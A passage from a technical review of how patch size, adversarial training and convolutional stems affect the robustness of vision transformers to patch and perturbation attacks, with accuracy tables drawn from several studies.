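| About 250 | 16 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| About 250 | All 196 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

With about 25 changed pixels, the ResNet does worse however widely they are spread. With about 250, the transformer does worse as long as they fall in eight token patches or fewer, even though at eight only about 31 of the 256 pixels in each have changed. At 16 token patches the two networks are about level, and beyond that the ResNet does worse. Fu and colleagues conclude that the density of changed pixels within a patch, along with the size of each change, decides which type of network is more robust. For the accumulation hypothesis, though, the more telling comparison is within the DeiT-S column. Spreading 250 pixels over 16 token patches hurts the transformer more than packing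 them into one. (An attacker free to use all 196 patches could still choose the best 16, so the slightly higher accuracy in the last row reflects an imperfect search.)

The two studies disagree about whether transformers or ResNets better withstand small changes to a patch. With changes to one patch limited to 8/255, Fu and colleagues report that accuracy drops from 79.5% to 66.8% for DeiT-S and from 76.2% to 51.2% for ResNet-50, so the ResNet loses twice as large a share of its correct answers. In the table from Gu and colleagues, the transformer does slightly worse at the same limit. Training may explain some of the disagreement, since Gu and colleagues trained both networks with the same recipe, while Fu and colleagues used published networks. Patch position may matter too. Fu and colleagues attacked the patch that looked most influential, whereas Gu and colleagues seem to have averaged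 over all positions. Averaging makes the ResNet look more robust, because ResNets are most vulnerable near the centre of the image, while transformers are about equally vulnerable everywhere.

Attacks did less damage in these early tests when they corrupted only part of a token. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) found transformers about as robust as ResNets, or more so, when the attack patches were smaller than a token patch, and less robust when they filled one. The study used only 300 images. When Lovisotto and colleagues shrank a single attack patch in the corner of the image from 16 pixels to 8, so that it covered a quarter of a token patch, ViT-B's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 50.1%.

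The same two papers report opposite effects of resolution. Lovisotto and colleagues kept the attack patch at 16 pixels and compared networks for 224-pixel and 384-pixel images, which have 196 and 576 tokens. DeiT-B's accuracy under attack was 13.1% at 224 pixels and about 40% at 384. Joshi and colleagues kept the attacked share of the image near 0.5% by allowing one attack patch at 224 pixels and three at 384. ViT's accuracy was then lower at the higher resolution, 1.3% compared with 13.6%. More tokens may therefore weaken an attack patch of fixed pixel size, but they did not help when the attacked area grew in proportion to the image.

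Some of these accuracies were too high because the attacks were too weak. In their comparison of architectures, Croce and Hein searched over all aligned positions and all positions centred on a corner of the grid. They reduced the accuracy of DeiT-S to 0% and ResNet-50 to 1.2%, where Fu and colleagues had reported 6.25% and 24%. The test images differed, but sampling error cannot explain the size of the ResNet-50 gap. Croce and Hein also reduced DeiT-B to 0%, where Lovisotto and colleagues had reported 13.1%, which casts doubt on the size of the resolution gap.

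Croce and Hein found that an attack patch straddling several tokens can be more effective than one aligned with a single token. XCiT-S, a transformer that exchanges information between neighbouring tokens through small convolutions, kept 6.7% accuracy against aligned patches and 4.9% against patches straddling four tokens. DeiT-S fell to 0% in both cases, although the aligned patches raised its loss much more.

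Differences in pre-training can matter as much as these factors. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested attack patches made on convolutional networks against several normally trained ViT-B/16-type transformers. Success rates ranged from 40.0% to 99.97%, even though all the transformers used the same token patch size.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training against small changes to the whole image also helps against attack patches, but much less. Fu and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18 on ImageNet with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. They then tested each model against PGD at 2/255 and against attack patches of unlimited strength. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

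| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, whole image | 1 attack patch | 2 attack patches | 4 attack patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | Normal | 72.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-Ti | Adversarial | 66.4 | 41.8 | 22.5 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Normal | 71.8 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 60.1 | 37.2 | 23.5 | 11.6 | 2.7 |

With adversarial training, DeiT-Ti gains 42 points of accuracy against PGD and 18 against a single attack patch, while ResNet-18 gains 37 and 11. The exact ratio between the two gains means little because it depends on the PGD radius, and the PGD gain would have been smaller at 8/255. Still, both networks kept over 60% of their clean accuracy under PGD, which alters the whole image, and less than 40% when the attacker controlled only 0.5% of the image. This is expected, because training included no changes larger than 4/255.

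After adversarial training, the transformer's particular weakness mostly disappears in the one-patch column, where the two networks are one point apart, about the standard error of either score. With two attack patches, the ResNet is clearly ahead, at 11.6% compared with 6.3%. Fu and colleagues also trained DeiT-Ti with a radius of 2/255. Doubling the radius to 4/255 raised accuracy against one attack patch from 19.8% to 22.5%, and against PGD from 40.1% to 41.8%. Stronger ℓ∞ training thus does not seem to reduce resistance to attack patches, at least in this range.

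Croce and Hein tested the effect of the grid itself on robust networks, using their stronger attack and 1,000 images. All three networks in the next table were adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Robust network | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Aligned attack patch | Straddling attack patch | Worse of the two per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 21.4 |
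| XCiT-S | 41.7 | 20.4 | 20.1 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 36.7 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 14.5 |

The table gives no good evidence that patch alignment matters for robust transformers. DeiT-S scores 2.2 points lower against patches that partly cover four tokens than against patches that fully cover one. But ResNet-50, which has no 16-pixel grid, scores 2.1 points higher against the straddling patches, so differences of this size evidently arise from the choice of positions alone.

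The most damaging positions also changed. In the normally trained DeiT-S, the loss an attacker could reach depended heavily on alignment, but in the robust networks of every architecture it was highest where the attack patch covered distinctive features of the object. An attack patch on a dog's head does harm partly because it hides the head, which changing the token size would not prevent.

The ranking of architectures also differs from *Patch-Fool*'s. The robust DeiT-S beats the robust ResNet-50 by 21.4% to 14.5%, whereas in *Patch-Fool* the robust DeiT-Ti was level with the ResNet-18 or behind it. The networks, training recipes and attacks all differ, so neither result settles whether robust transformers resist attack patches better than convolutional networks do.

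The main gap in the evidence on patch size is that both studies used transformers designed around a single token patch size. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published test that attacks robust transformers differing only in token patch size, such as 8, 16 and 32 pixels. Such a test would have to keep the attack patch the same size in pixels. If the attack patch always matched the token patch, the attacker would control a quarter as much of the image each time the patch size halved, and smaller token patches would look more robust for that reason alone.

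### Small changes spread over the whole image

An unlimited attack patch can concentrate a large change in a few tokens, while a whole-image perturbation spreads a small change across all of them. At 4/255, the whole-image perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most 6.1, divided among 196 tokens. Turning a single mid-grey token patch fully black or white gives a norm of 13.9, all in one token. The patch attacker can replace that token outright, whereas in the earlier calculation a whole-image attacker could rotate a token computed with random weights by only about 9 degrees.

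Fu and colleagues found that a single attack patch visibly altered the attention maps of a normally trained DeiT-S, while a weak whole-image PGD attack with a radius of 0.003 (about 0.8/255) left them nearly unchanged through the layers. Lovisotto and colleagues offer a reason. In most cases, the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights is about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the vectors being averaged, so gradient attacks tend to change what the tokens contain rather than the attention weights between them. This weakens the case for treating patch attacks as a concentrated version of whole-image attacks, although nobody has repeated these measurements on a robust transformer.

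Attack patches with a tight limit per pixel are a closer match. With four patches and a limit of 8/255, Fu and colleagues report 28.3% accuracy for the normally trained DeiT-S and 15.0% for ResNet-50. The transformer is also more accurate under whole-image PGD at 0.003, with 11.4% against 1.4%. In these tests, ResNet-50 does better only when the changes are both large and fairly concentrated.

Among robust networks, accuracy against attack patches does not predict accuracy against whole-image attacks. Of seven that Croce and Hein compared, DeiT-S had the lowest ℓ∞ robust accuracy, though narrowly, and the second-highest accuracy against attack patches. Giving a ResNet-50 a first layer that works on separate patches, together with a cheaper type of convolution, raised its ℓ∞ accuracy from 36.7% to 44.0%. Against attack patches it rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, well within sampling error. (The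 modified network also had slightly stronger attacks during training.)

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested concentration directly, though without reference to the token grid. It fixed the total change to an image at an ℓ1 norm of 20 and then capped the change to any single value. On a robust XCiT-S, one attack kept at least 95% of its success only without a cap. Another kept all of its success with a cap of 4/255, although its search procedure also changed slightly when the cap applied. Whether this network is more vulnerable to concentrated changes thus depends on the attack used to test it. Even with that cap, an attacker can make the whole change using 1,275 values, less than 1% of the image's values, while the usual ℓ∞ attacker may change every value.

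## Smaller patches at a fixed image size

The most direct test would be to train the same transformer adversarially at several patch sizes, keep the images and training recipe fixed, and run AutoAttack on each network. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published this experiment. Researchers have either varied the patch size without adversarial training, or trained adversarially and changed other things along with the patch size. Without adversarial training, smaller patches raise clean accuracy but in most cases lower accuracy under a weak attack. With adversarial training, the networks with the smallest patches reach very high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they were also trained on 50 million synthetic images.

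### What adversarial training studies have varied

Two of the most thorough studies of adversarial training for transformers did not vary patch size. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 networks on 100 ImageNet classes to find a good recipe. They compared several architectures, all 16 combinations of four strong data augmentations, several values of weight decay, and different warm-up periods in which the attack radius grows from zero. The patches were 16 pixels wide throughout. Mo and colleagues varied pre-training, gradient clipping, augmentation, optimiser and training length, and used 4-pixel patches in all their ViT runs on CIFAR-10.

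XCiT, the architecture Debenedetti and colleagues chose, would have suited a patch-size test. Its attention compares feature channels instead of pairs of tokens, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the token count, not its square. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that XCiT's designers chose this form of attention because smaller patches work better but make ordinary attention too compute-intensive. A robust XCiT with 8-pixel patches would therefore have needed roughly four times as much compute per image as the 16-pixel version.

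The two studies show how much robust accuracy can change at a fixed patch size. The table gives ImageNet accuracies, in per cent, before and after a change in training.

| Network | Change in training | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | Lighter augmentation, radius warm-up, stronger weight decay | 71.7 → 72.3 | 28.7 → 41.8 |
| DeiT-S | Same as above | 66.3 → 66.8 | 32.7 → 37.9 |
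| ViT-B | Weakened attacks in the early epochs | 62.3 → 69.1 | 28.8 → 34.6 |
| Swin-B | Same as above | 73.3 → 74.4 | 37.9 → 38.6 |

XCiT-S12 gained 13 points of robust accuracy from its training recipe alone, which is another reason not to attribute differences between published networks to patch size.

The last two rows contain a rough patch-size comparison. Swin-B starts from 4-pixel patches and merges neighbouring tokens in later layers, while ViT-B keeps its 16-pixel patches. Mo and colleagues trained both for ten epochs against the same attack, and Swin-B came out 9.1 points ahead. But when they weakened the attacks early in training, by randomly removing the perturbation from some patches and blocking some of the gradient through attention, the lead shrank to 4.0 points. More than half of the apparent advantage thus depended on how well the recipe suited ViT-B. The remaining four points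 could come from Swin's local attention windows or its merging of tokens as easily as from its small patches. (AdvXL, a large-scale adversarial training project, has a similar problem, because moving from its ViT-L/16 to its ViT-H/14 enlarges the network and shrinks the patches at once.)

### Clean accuracy

The effect of patch size on clean accuracy is much better established. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as they reduced the patch size, down to a single pixel. At that size, a 224×224 image becomes 50,176 tokens, and a Base-sized model reaches 84.6% accuracy on ImageNet.

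Small medical images show a similar pattern. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) compared patch sizes on images and three-dimensional scans 28 pixels wide, with the largest patch covering the whole input. On one set of two-dimensional images, 2-pixel patches gave the highest accuracy. On a set of three-dimensional scans of blood vessels, patches of a single voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) did best, beating the whole-input patch by about 22 percentage points. The advantage of the best patch size shrank with less training data, to 15.9 points with 40% of the scans and 11.9 points with 20%, where patches 2 voxels wide did best.

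These gains may not carry over to accuracy under attack. In the table above, XCiT-S12 gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 13.1 points of robust accuracy from the same change, while ViT-B gained 6.8 and 5.8. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, since a network that misclassifies the original image cannot count as robust on it. But the robust accuracy of robust ImageNet networks is usually 20 to 35 points below their clean accuracy, so raising clean accuracy by a few points does not guarantee higher robust accuracy.

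The dependence on data may matter more for adversarial training, which tends to overfit when data are scarce. If small patches need more data to be beneficial, a patch-size ablation on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images could produce different results from one on ImageNet.

### Patches of 16 and 32 pixels under attack

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of normally trained networks, and it has the best-matched comparison of patch sizes that includes attacks. It tests saved networks from the original vision transformer project, in two model sizes and with three sets of pre-training data. Each combination has a version with 16-pixel patches and one with 32-pixel patches. At an image size of 384 pixels, which most of the networks take, these give 576 and 144 tokens.

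The attacks could change each pixel value by up to one grey level (1/255), which is a quarter of the usual ImageNet radius. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,000 images, first without an attack, then under eight-step PGD, then under the one-step fast gradient sign method.

| Pre-training data | Size | Clean, P = 16 | Clean, P = 32 | PGD, P = 16 | PGD, P = 32 | One step, P = 16 | One step, P = 32 |
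|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | B | 77.8 | 73.0 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 30.6 | 31.5 |
| | L | 75.4 | 71.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 | 27.8 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet-21k, 12.8 million | B | 83.4 | 81.1 | 10.3 | 15.9 | 31.3 | 36.7 |
| | L | 85.3 | 81.9 | 16.2 | 24.7 | 40.5 | 41.6 |
| JFT-300M, 300 million | B | 85.6 | 81.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 22.9 | 25.7 |
| | L | 86.4 | 86.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 43.2 | 40.9 |

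Under PGD, the network with larger patches keeps more accuracy in five of the six pairs, even though it usually starts from a lower clean accuracy. The accumulation hypothesis predicts the opposite. Three of the six accuracy gaps, of 4.1 to 8.5 points, are well outside sampling error. The other three, including the one that favours smaller patches, are at most about three points and could be partly due to chance.

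However, the attack was weak because both its radius and its steps were small. Each of the eight PGD steps moved a pixel value by an eighth of a grey level, so a value could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction. A stronger attack would lower all the scores and might change their order. At the usual radius of 4/255, strong attacks reduce the accuracy of normally trained transformers to 0%, which would make it impossible to compare patch sizes. Adversarial training also changes which image features a network relies on, so it could change the ranking of patch sizes.

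Bhojanapalli and colleagues noticed that transformers do worse relative to convolutional networks under the one-step attack than under PGD. They suggest that the large linear embedding coordinates the gradient over a wide area, which makes a single step more effective. If so, this effect should be stronger with 32-pixel patches than with 16-pixel patches. The results give some support to this prediction, since in all six pairs the 32-pixel network compares less favourably with its 16-pixel counterpart under the one-step attack than under PGD, although in two pairs the comparison shifts by only 0.2 points.

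This could matter for adversarial training on ImageNet, which usually relies on attacks of only a few steps. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, on their more robust networks, few-step attacks came closer to doing as much damage as a 200-step attack. If large patches make few-step attacks more effective, they might help training by supplying stronger examples with the same amount of computation. Nobody has tested this, and the six pairs above had no adversarial training.

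Smaller patches do better against other kinds of change. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also searched 2,511 combinations of shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees for one that fooled the network. Networks with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy than convolutional networks of comparable size, while those with 16-pixel patches held up about as well as the convolutional networks. On images with ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, the 16-pixel version did better in all six pairs, by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

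Patch size also affects how much the networks rely on shape rather than texture. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the 32-pixel networks classified by shape more often than their counterparts in all six pairs. For the Large model trained only on ImageNet, the 32-pixel version did so 41.1% of the time, compared with 23.3% for its counterpart. A network that relies on fine texture might be easier to disturb with small pixel changes, which would fit the PGD results, but the study did not test this.

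### Why CIFAR images need tiny patches

Most adversarially trained transformers with patches smaller than 14 pixels were built for CIFAR, whose images are 32 pixels wide. These models need small patches because 16-pixel patches would give them only four tokens.

| Patch side P | Tokens from a 32-pixel image | Values per token patch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 768 |
| 8 | 16 | 192 |
| 4 | 64 | 48 |
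| 2 | 256 | 12 |

Splitting a 32-pixel CIFAR image into 16-pixel patches gives only four tokens, so attention has very little to compare, and each token embedding is a single linear projection of a quarter of the image. Using 2-pixel patches gives 256 tokens, the same number as ViT-L/14 on a 224-pixel image. A CIFAR transformer described as "small-patch" therefore usually has a normal number of tokens or fewer.

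An ImageNet network can be converted to smaller patches in several ways. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) shrank the 16-by-16 embedding filters of a pre-trained ViT-B/16 to 4 by 4 to make ViT-B/4, then trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was higher than that of a ResNet-18 and comparable to that of the much larger WideResNet-34-10. Mo and colleagues shrank the filters in the same way. XCiT builds each token with four convolutions that each halve the width of the image, so it has no single embedding matrix to shrink. Debenedetti and colleagues made the first two convolutions keep the full width, which turns 16-pixel patches into 4-pixel ones.

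Rebuffi and colleagues let the patches overlap instead. They used 4-pixel patches but started a new one every 2 pixels, which gives 15 positions along each side and 225 tokens (or 256 with a one-pixel border around the image). Non-overlapping 4-pixel patches would give 64.

With overlapping patches, the identity d = N × 3P² no longer holds, because each interior pixel contributes to four tokens. The token count can therefore change while the image size, input dimension and number of pixels per token stay fixed, which is impossible with separate patches. Training one network with a stride of 4 pixels and another with a stride of 2, with everything else equal, would test whether extra tokens help by themselves. The comparison would not fully isolate the effect of token count, because overlap also gives each pixel several paths into the network.

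### Two-pixel patches and 50 million extra images

Some of the highest robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 come from transformers with 2-pixel patches. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy. Most of the training images came from a set of 50 million generated by a diffusion model.

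After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. WRN-70-16, a convolutional network from the WideResNet family that had long led the CIFAR-10 rankings, scored 70.69% when trained with the same number of generated images and epochs. The transformer uses 21.85 billion operations per image, compared with 38.81 billion for WRN-70-16, and has about a third as many parameters. Its lead of 0.6 points is small relative to the standard error of each score, which is about 0.45 points on 10,000 test images. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs.

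This comparison shows that a plain transformer can match or beat a WideResNet on small images. It does not directly test the effect of patch size, because WideResNets have no patches and every transformer in the paper uses 2-pixel patches. Wu and colleagues also varied several other parts of their training, and these runs show how much of the result could be due to factors other than patch size.

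| Change, with 2-pixel patches throughout | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2, share of generated images raised from 0 to 80% | 56.9 → 73.5 | PGD, 40 steps |
| ViT-B/2, 2,000 to 6,000 epochs | 71.3 → 72.5 | AutoAttack |
| ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2, both 2,000 epochs | 71.3 → 72.2 | AutoAttack |
| ViT-L/2, 2,000 to 10,000 epochs | 72.2 → 75.0 | AutoAttack |

The generated images add 16.7 points, far more than tripling the training time (1.2) or moving to the larger network (0.9). The optimiser was also essential for ViT-B/2, which reached 94.35% clean accuracy with Lion, a newer optimiser, but only 75.06% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice for WideResNets. The paper reports no robust score for the SGD run. Switching a smaller WideResNet from SGD to Lion changed its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

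It is tempting to set ViT-B/2 beside the ViT-B with 4-pixel patches that Mo and colleagues trained, which scored 49.06% under AutoAttack. The two have the same architecture apart from the patches, and the gap is 22 points. But Mo and colleagues used no generated images. Without them, ViT-B/2 scores 56.9% under PGD, while the 4-pixel network scores 53.0%, so only about four points remain. (The PGD runs had 40 and 20 steps, but extra steps barely lower the 4-pixel network's score.)

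Patch size might account for some of those four points, but so might many other differences between the studies. Mo and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it for 40 epochs with SGD. Wu and colleagues describe no pre-training and ran this ablation for 1,000 epochs, with a different loss and optimiser. Pre-training favours the 4-pixel network, since it raised robust accuracy by about 16 points in the experiments of Mo and colleagues. They also found that doubling the training time to 80 epochs did not help, so longer training is not an obvious explanation for the higher score of ViT-B/2. The comparison is compatible with a real benefit from smaller patches, but it cannot establish that benefit or its size.

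Small patches might also help the network use extra data. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained an XCiT-S12 with 4-pixel patches on CIFAR-10 from scratch, adding synthetic images raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 39.5% to 47.9%. ViT-B/2, which has 2-pixel patches, gained twice as much. The medical-image study also found that small patches helped more when data were plentiful. But the two CIFAR experiments used different generated images, architectures and attacks, so the difference in gains may have nothing to do with patch size.

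A proper ablation on CIFAR-10 would train ViT-B/4 and ViT-B/2 on the same 50 million images for the same number of epochs, and tune the optimiser separately for each patch size. Mo and colleagues found that SGD worked better than AdamW for their pre-trained 4-pixel network, but SGD failed for ViT-B/2. Pre-training may explain the difference, but if patch size also contributes, using the same recipe for both networks would favour one of them.

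### Extra tokens that carry no pixels

Adding tokens that contain no part of the image can separate the effect of more tokens from that of fewer pixels per token. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, did this with DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pre-trained without labels. They froze the network's weights and appended ten vectors to its sequence of image tokens. They trained these vectors to make the network's output on an attacked image resemble its normal output on the clean one. Training took fewer than 200 steps with eight images each.

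Under PGD, ImageNet accuracy rose from 0.0% to 50.0% for the Base model and from 0.3% to 62.9% for the Large model. Clean accuracy fell by only half a percentage point on average across the eight models tested.

These figures measure accuracy against an attacker who knew the original network but not the added tokens, and who computed each perturbation without them. Pulfer and colleagues call this a white-box attack because the attacker has all the original weights, but it is in effect a transfer attack from an undefended network to a defended one. The same is true of their AutoAttack results, in which the Base model's accuracy rises from 0.9% to 46.4%. They acknowledge that an attacker could train similar tokens and use them to build a stronger attack. Their scores cannot be compared with those of adversarially trained networks, which are tested against an attacker who knows the whole network.

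Pulfer and colleagues tried adding 1, 10, 20 and 50 tokens. A single token already corrected much of the damage to the network's output, and going beyond ten brought little or no further improvement. They measured this by training loss, not by accuracy under attack. The benefit seems to come from what the added tokens learned, which one or a few of them can hold. If it came from the length of the sequence, it should have kept growing as they added tokens.

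A second comparison in the same study also indicates that extra tokens not trained for robustness provide almost none. DINOv2 has a version with register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that were present during pre-training and contain no pixel data either. In this comparison, the attacker knew the whole network, including the registers. Under attack, the four models without registers kept 0.0 to 0.3% of their accuracy, and the four with registers kept 0.0 to 0.9%.

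Both comparisons add far fewer tokens than a smaller patch size would. With DINOv2's 14-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives 256 tokens, so ten more lengthen the sequence by 4% and fifty by 20%. Halving the patch side would add 768. The networks were also frozen or normally trained, and adversarially trained networks might benefit more from a longer sequence.

A closer test would be to adversarially train ViT-B/16 with 588 extra tokens that contain no pixel data, raising its total from 196 to 784, the same as ViT-B/8. The two networks would then do nearly the same amount of computation on the same image. If ViT-B/8 were still more robust, the cause would be its smaller patches rather than sequence length.

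## Convolutional stems in place of separate patches

Replacing a PatchStem with a ConvStem changes how pixels are combined into tokens without changing the number of tokens, so comparing the two can help show whether large separate patches make a robust transformer worse. The replacement raised the robust accuracy of a ViT-S/16 by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the training recipe, but had little effect on networks with 4-pixel patches, which suggests that large separate patches are harmful. However, convolutional stems also make transformers easier to train, and the published experiments do not fully separate the two effects.

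### From 224 pixels to a 14 by 14 grid

Xiao, Singh and colleagues introduced this design in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) to make ordinary training more stable. The image passes through four convolutions in a row. Each slides a 3-by-3 window over its input two positions at a time (a stride of 2), which halves the grid's height and width.

| Layer | Grid after the layer | Channels in ViT-S | Image area behind each position |
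|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 48 | 3 × 3 pixels |
| 2 | 56 × 56 | 96 | 7 × 7 |
| 3 | 28 × 28 | 192 | 15 × 15 |
| 4 | 14 × 14 | 384 | 31 × 31 |

A final 1-by-1 convolution mixes the channels at each position. This produces 196 tokens of 384 values each, as does a PatchStem with 16-pixel patches. Xiao and colleagues put batch normalisation and a ReLU after each 3-by-3 convolution. For adversarial training, Singh and colleagues instead used layer normalisation and GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

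Each token now depends on a 31-by-31 window of the image, which holds 2,883 values, nearly four times the 768 in a 16-pixel patch. Neighbouring windows overlap by 15 pixels. But each first-layer value is a weighted sum of at most 27 raw pixel values. By the earlier estimate for random weights, an attacker at 4/255 can move one such value by about 0.07, compared with 0.35 for one coordinate of a 16-pixel patch embedding. Later convolutions can add these shifts together, so the resulting token is not necessarily more robust.

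The convolutional stem needs 435 million operations per image, compared with 58 million for the patch stem. This raises the total for ViT-S from 4.61 to 4.99 billion operations, or by 8.1%, and the parameter count by 3.3%. In ViT-B, computation rises by only 2.0%. Xiao and colleagues removed one transformer block to compensate, but Singh and colleagues kept them all, so the ConvStem networks in their comparisons are slightly larger than the PatchStem networks.

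### Robust accuracy of ViT-S

Singh and colleagues trained both versions of ViT-S against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 and tested them with AutoAttack on the 5,000 RobustBench images. They first trained from random weights for 50 epochs with simple random crops, then added one improvement at a time. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy with the PatchStem, then with the ConvStem.

| Training recipe | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, radius 2 | ℓ1, radius 75 |
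|---|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 61.5 → 62.8 | 31.8 → 34.4 | 35.5 → 39.2 | 15.1 → 20.4 |
| + clean pre-training | 66.8 → 71.2 | 39.1 → 44.3 | 34.5 → 47.1 | 12.6 → 23.2 |
| + heavy augmentation | 65.2 → 69.9 | 39.2 → 44.0 | 37.3 → 47.1 | 16.2 → 25.9 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 69.2 → 72.5 | 44.0 → 48.1 | 37.5 → 50.4 | 15.1 → 26.7 |

The ConvStem wins in every cell, and its largest gains are against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which neither network met in training.

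The first row is the fairest comparison because the pre-trained networks in the lower rows did not start equally. Singh and colleagues downloaded a normally trained network for the PatchStem. No such network existed with a ConvStem, so they attached a randomly initialized stem to the downloaded transformer blocks and trained the whole network on clean images for another 100 epochs. This extra training could have inflated the gain in the lower rows, but it seems to explain little of it. When they skipped it in separate runs and began adversarial training with the random stem, the ConvStem network reached 43.3% and the PatchStem network 39.2%, so 4.1 of the 4.8 points gained in the third row remained.

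Extra computation probably explains about one point of the gain. Under the same 50-epoch recipe, the medium-sized ViT-M with a PatchStem uses 74% more computation than ViT-S and scores 8 points higher. If robust accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation, an 8.1% increase in computation would add 1.1 points. This is a rough estimate, since ViT-M also started from a different pre-trained network.

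Larger transformers benefit less from the ConvStem. After 50 epochs it raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 47.2% to 48.8% for ViT-M and from 50.0% to 52.6% for ViT-B. Accuracy under ℓ1 attacks fell from 29.2% to 28.1% for ViT-M and from 33.1% to 31.2% for ViT-B, so the ℓ1 improvement in ViT-S does not hold for all transformers with convolutional stems.

### Stems that shrink the image sooner

Singh and colleagues also tried other ways of reducing each side of the image from 224 pixels to 14 positions in ViT-S. Every convolutional stem in these runs started from random weights, while the transformer blocks were pre-trained. Layers that halve the grid's side length use 3-by-3 windows, and layers that divide it by four use 7-by-7 windows.

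| Stem | Operations, billions | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchStem | 4.61 | 65.1 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| Four halvings (the standard ConvStem) | 4.99 | 68.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 27.0 |
| Four halvings, fewer channels | 4.71 | 64.8 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 28.3 |
| Division by four, twice | 4.78 | 64.5 | 40.3 | 46.2 | 32.3 |
| Division by four, two halvings, one layer at constant size | 4.84 | 64.7 | 40.4 | 46.4 | 32.6 |
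| Division by four, twice, then two layers at constant size | 4.81 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 33.2 |

Shrinking the image earlier lowers ℓ∞ accuracy and raises ℓ1 accuracy. The stem in the last row is no more accurate than the PatchStem under the ℓ∞ attack, but it is twice as accurate under the ℓ1 attack.

Overlap between windows does not by itself explain the ℓ∞ gain. A stem that divides resolution by four twice gives each token the same 31-by-31 window, with the same overlap, as one that halves it four times, but its ℓ∞ accuracy is 3 points lower. The number of layers does not explain the gain either, since the stem with one division by four and two halvings has the same number of layers and the same channel counts as the standard ConvStem but scores 2.9 points lower. The remaining differences are the faster early reduction, the larger windows that come with it, and a small difference in computation.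 This fits the idea that coarse early sampling hurts against ℓ∞ attacks, but that idea does not explain why the same sampling should help against ℓ1 attacks. Singh and colleagues leave open the cause of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 gains.

Singh and colleagues ran a similar ablation on ConvNeXt-T, the smallest ConvNeXt they trained. With stems that all halved the resolution twice, narrowing the first window from 7 to 5 to 3 pixels raised ℓ1 accuracy from 18.7% to 21.2% to 27.7%, whereas in ViT-S the stems with wide first windows had done best against ℓ1 attacks. Some of these differences may reflect how well a randomly initialized stem can learn in a short adversarial training run. When the 5-pixel and 3-pixel versions were trained on clean images before adversarial training, they ended up almost equally robust under all three norms.

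### Networks with smaller patches

If coarse patches are the problem, a ConvStem should help less when the patches are already small. ConvNeXt starts from 4-pixel patches, so its ConvStem halves the resolution only twice. Singh and colleagues also trained Isotropic ConvNeXt, which uses convolutions instead of attention. Like a vision transformer, it makes 16-pixel patches and keeps a 14 by 14 grid throughout. The table shows the change in ℓ∞ robust accuracy, in percentage points, from switching to a ConvStem.

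| Training recipe | ViT-S, 16-pixel patches | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, 16-pixel | ConvNeXt-T, 4-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | +2.6 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| + clean pre-training | +5.2 | +2.9 | +0.6 |
| + heavy augmentation | +4.8 | +3.6 | +1.0 |
| + 300 epochs | +4.1 | +1.7 | +0.9 |

The gains correlate more with patch size than with the use of attention. Isotropic ConvNeXt, which has no attention, gains more than ConvNeXt-T under every recipe. The larger ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B gain 0.1 points or less.

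Even the one-point gain for ConvNeXt-T may come from the extra clean training. Without that training, the ConvStem version scored 46.2%, slightly below the PatchStem version's 46.5%.

Singh and colleagues also tried the reverse swap on InternImage, a recent convolutional network that comes with a ConvStem, by replacing that stem with ConvNeXt's 4-pixel PatchStem. Accuracy stayed at 47.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, but fell from 48.5% to 47.2% under ℓ2 attacks and from 25.9% to 24.5% under ℓ1 attacks.

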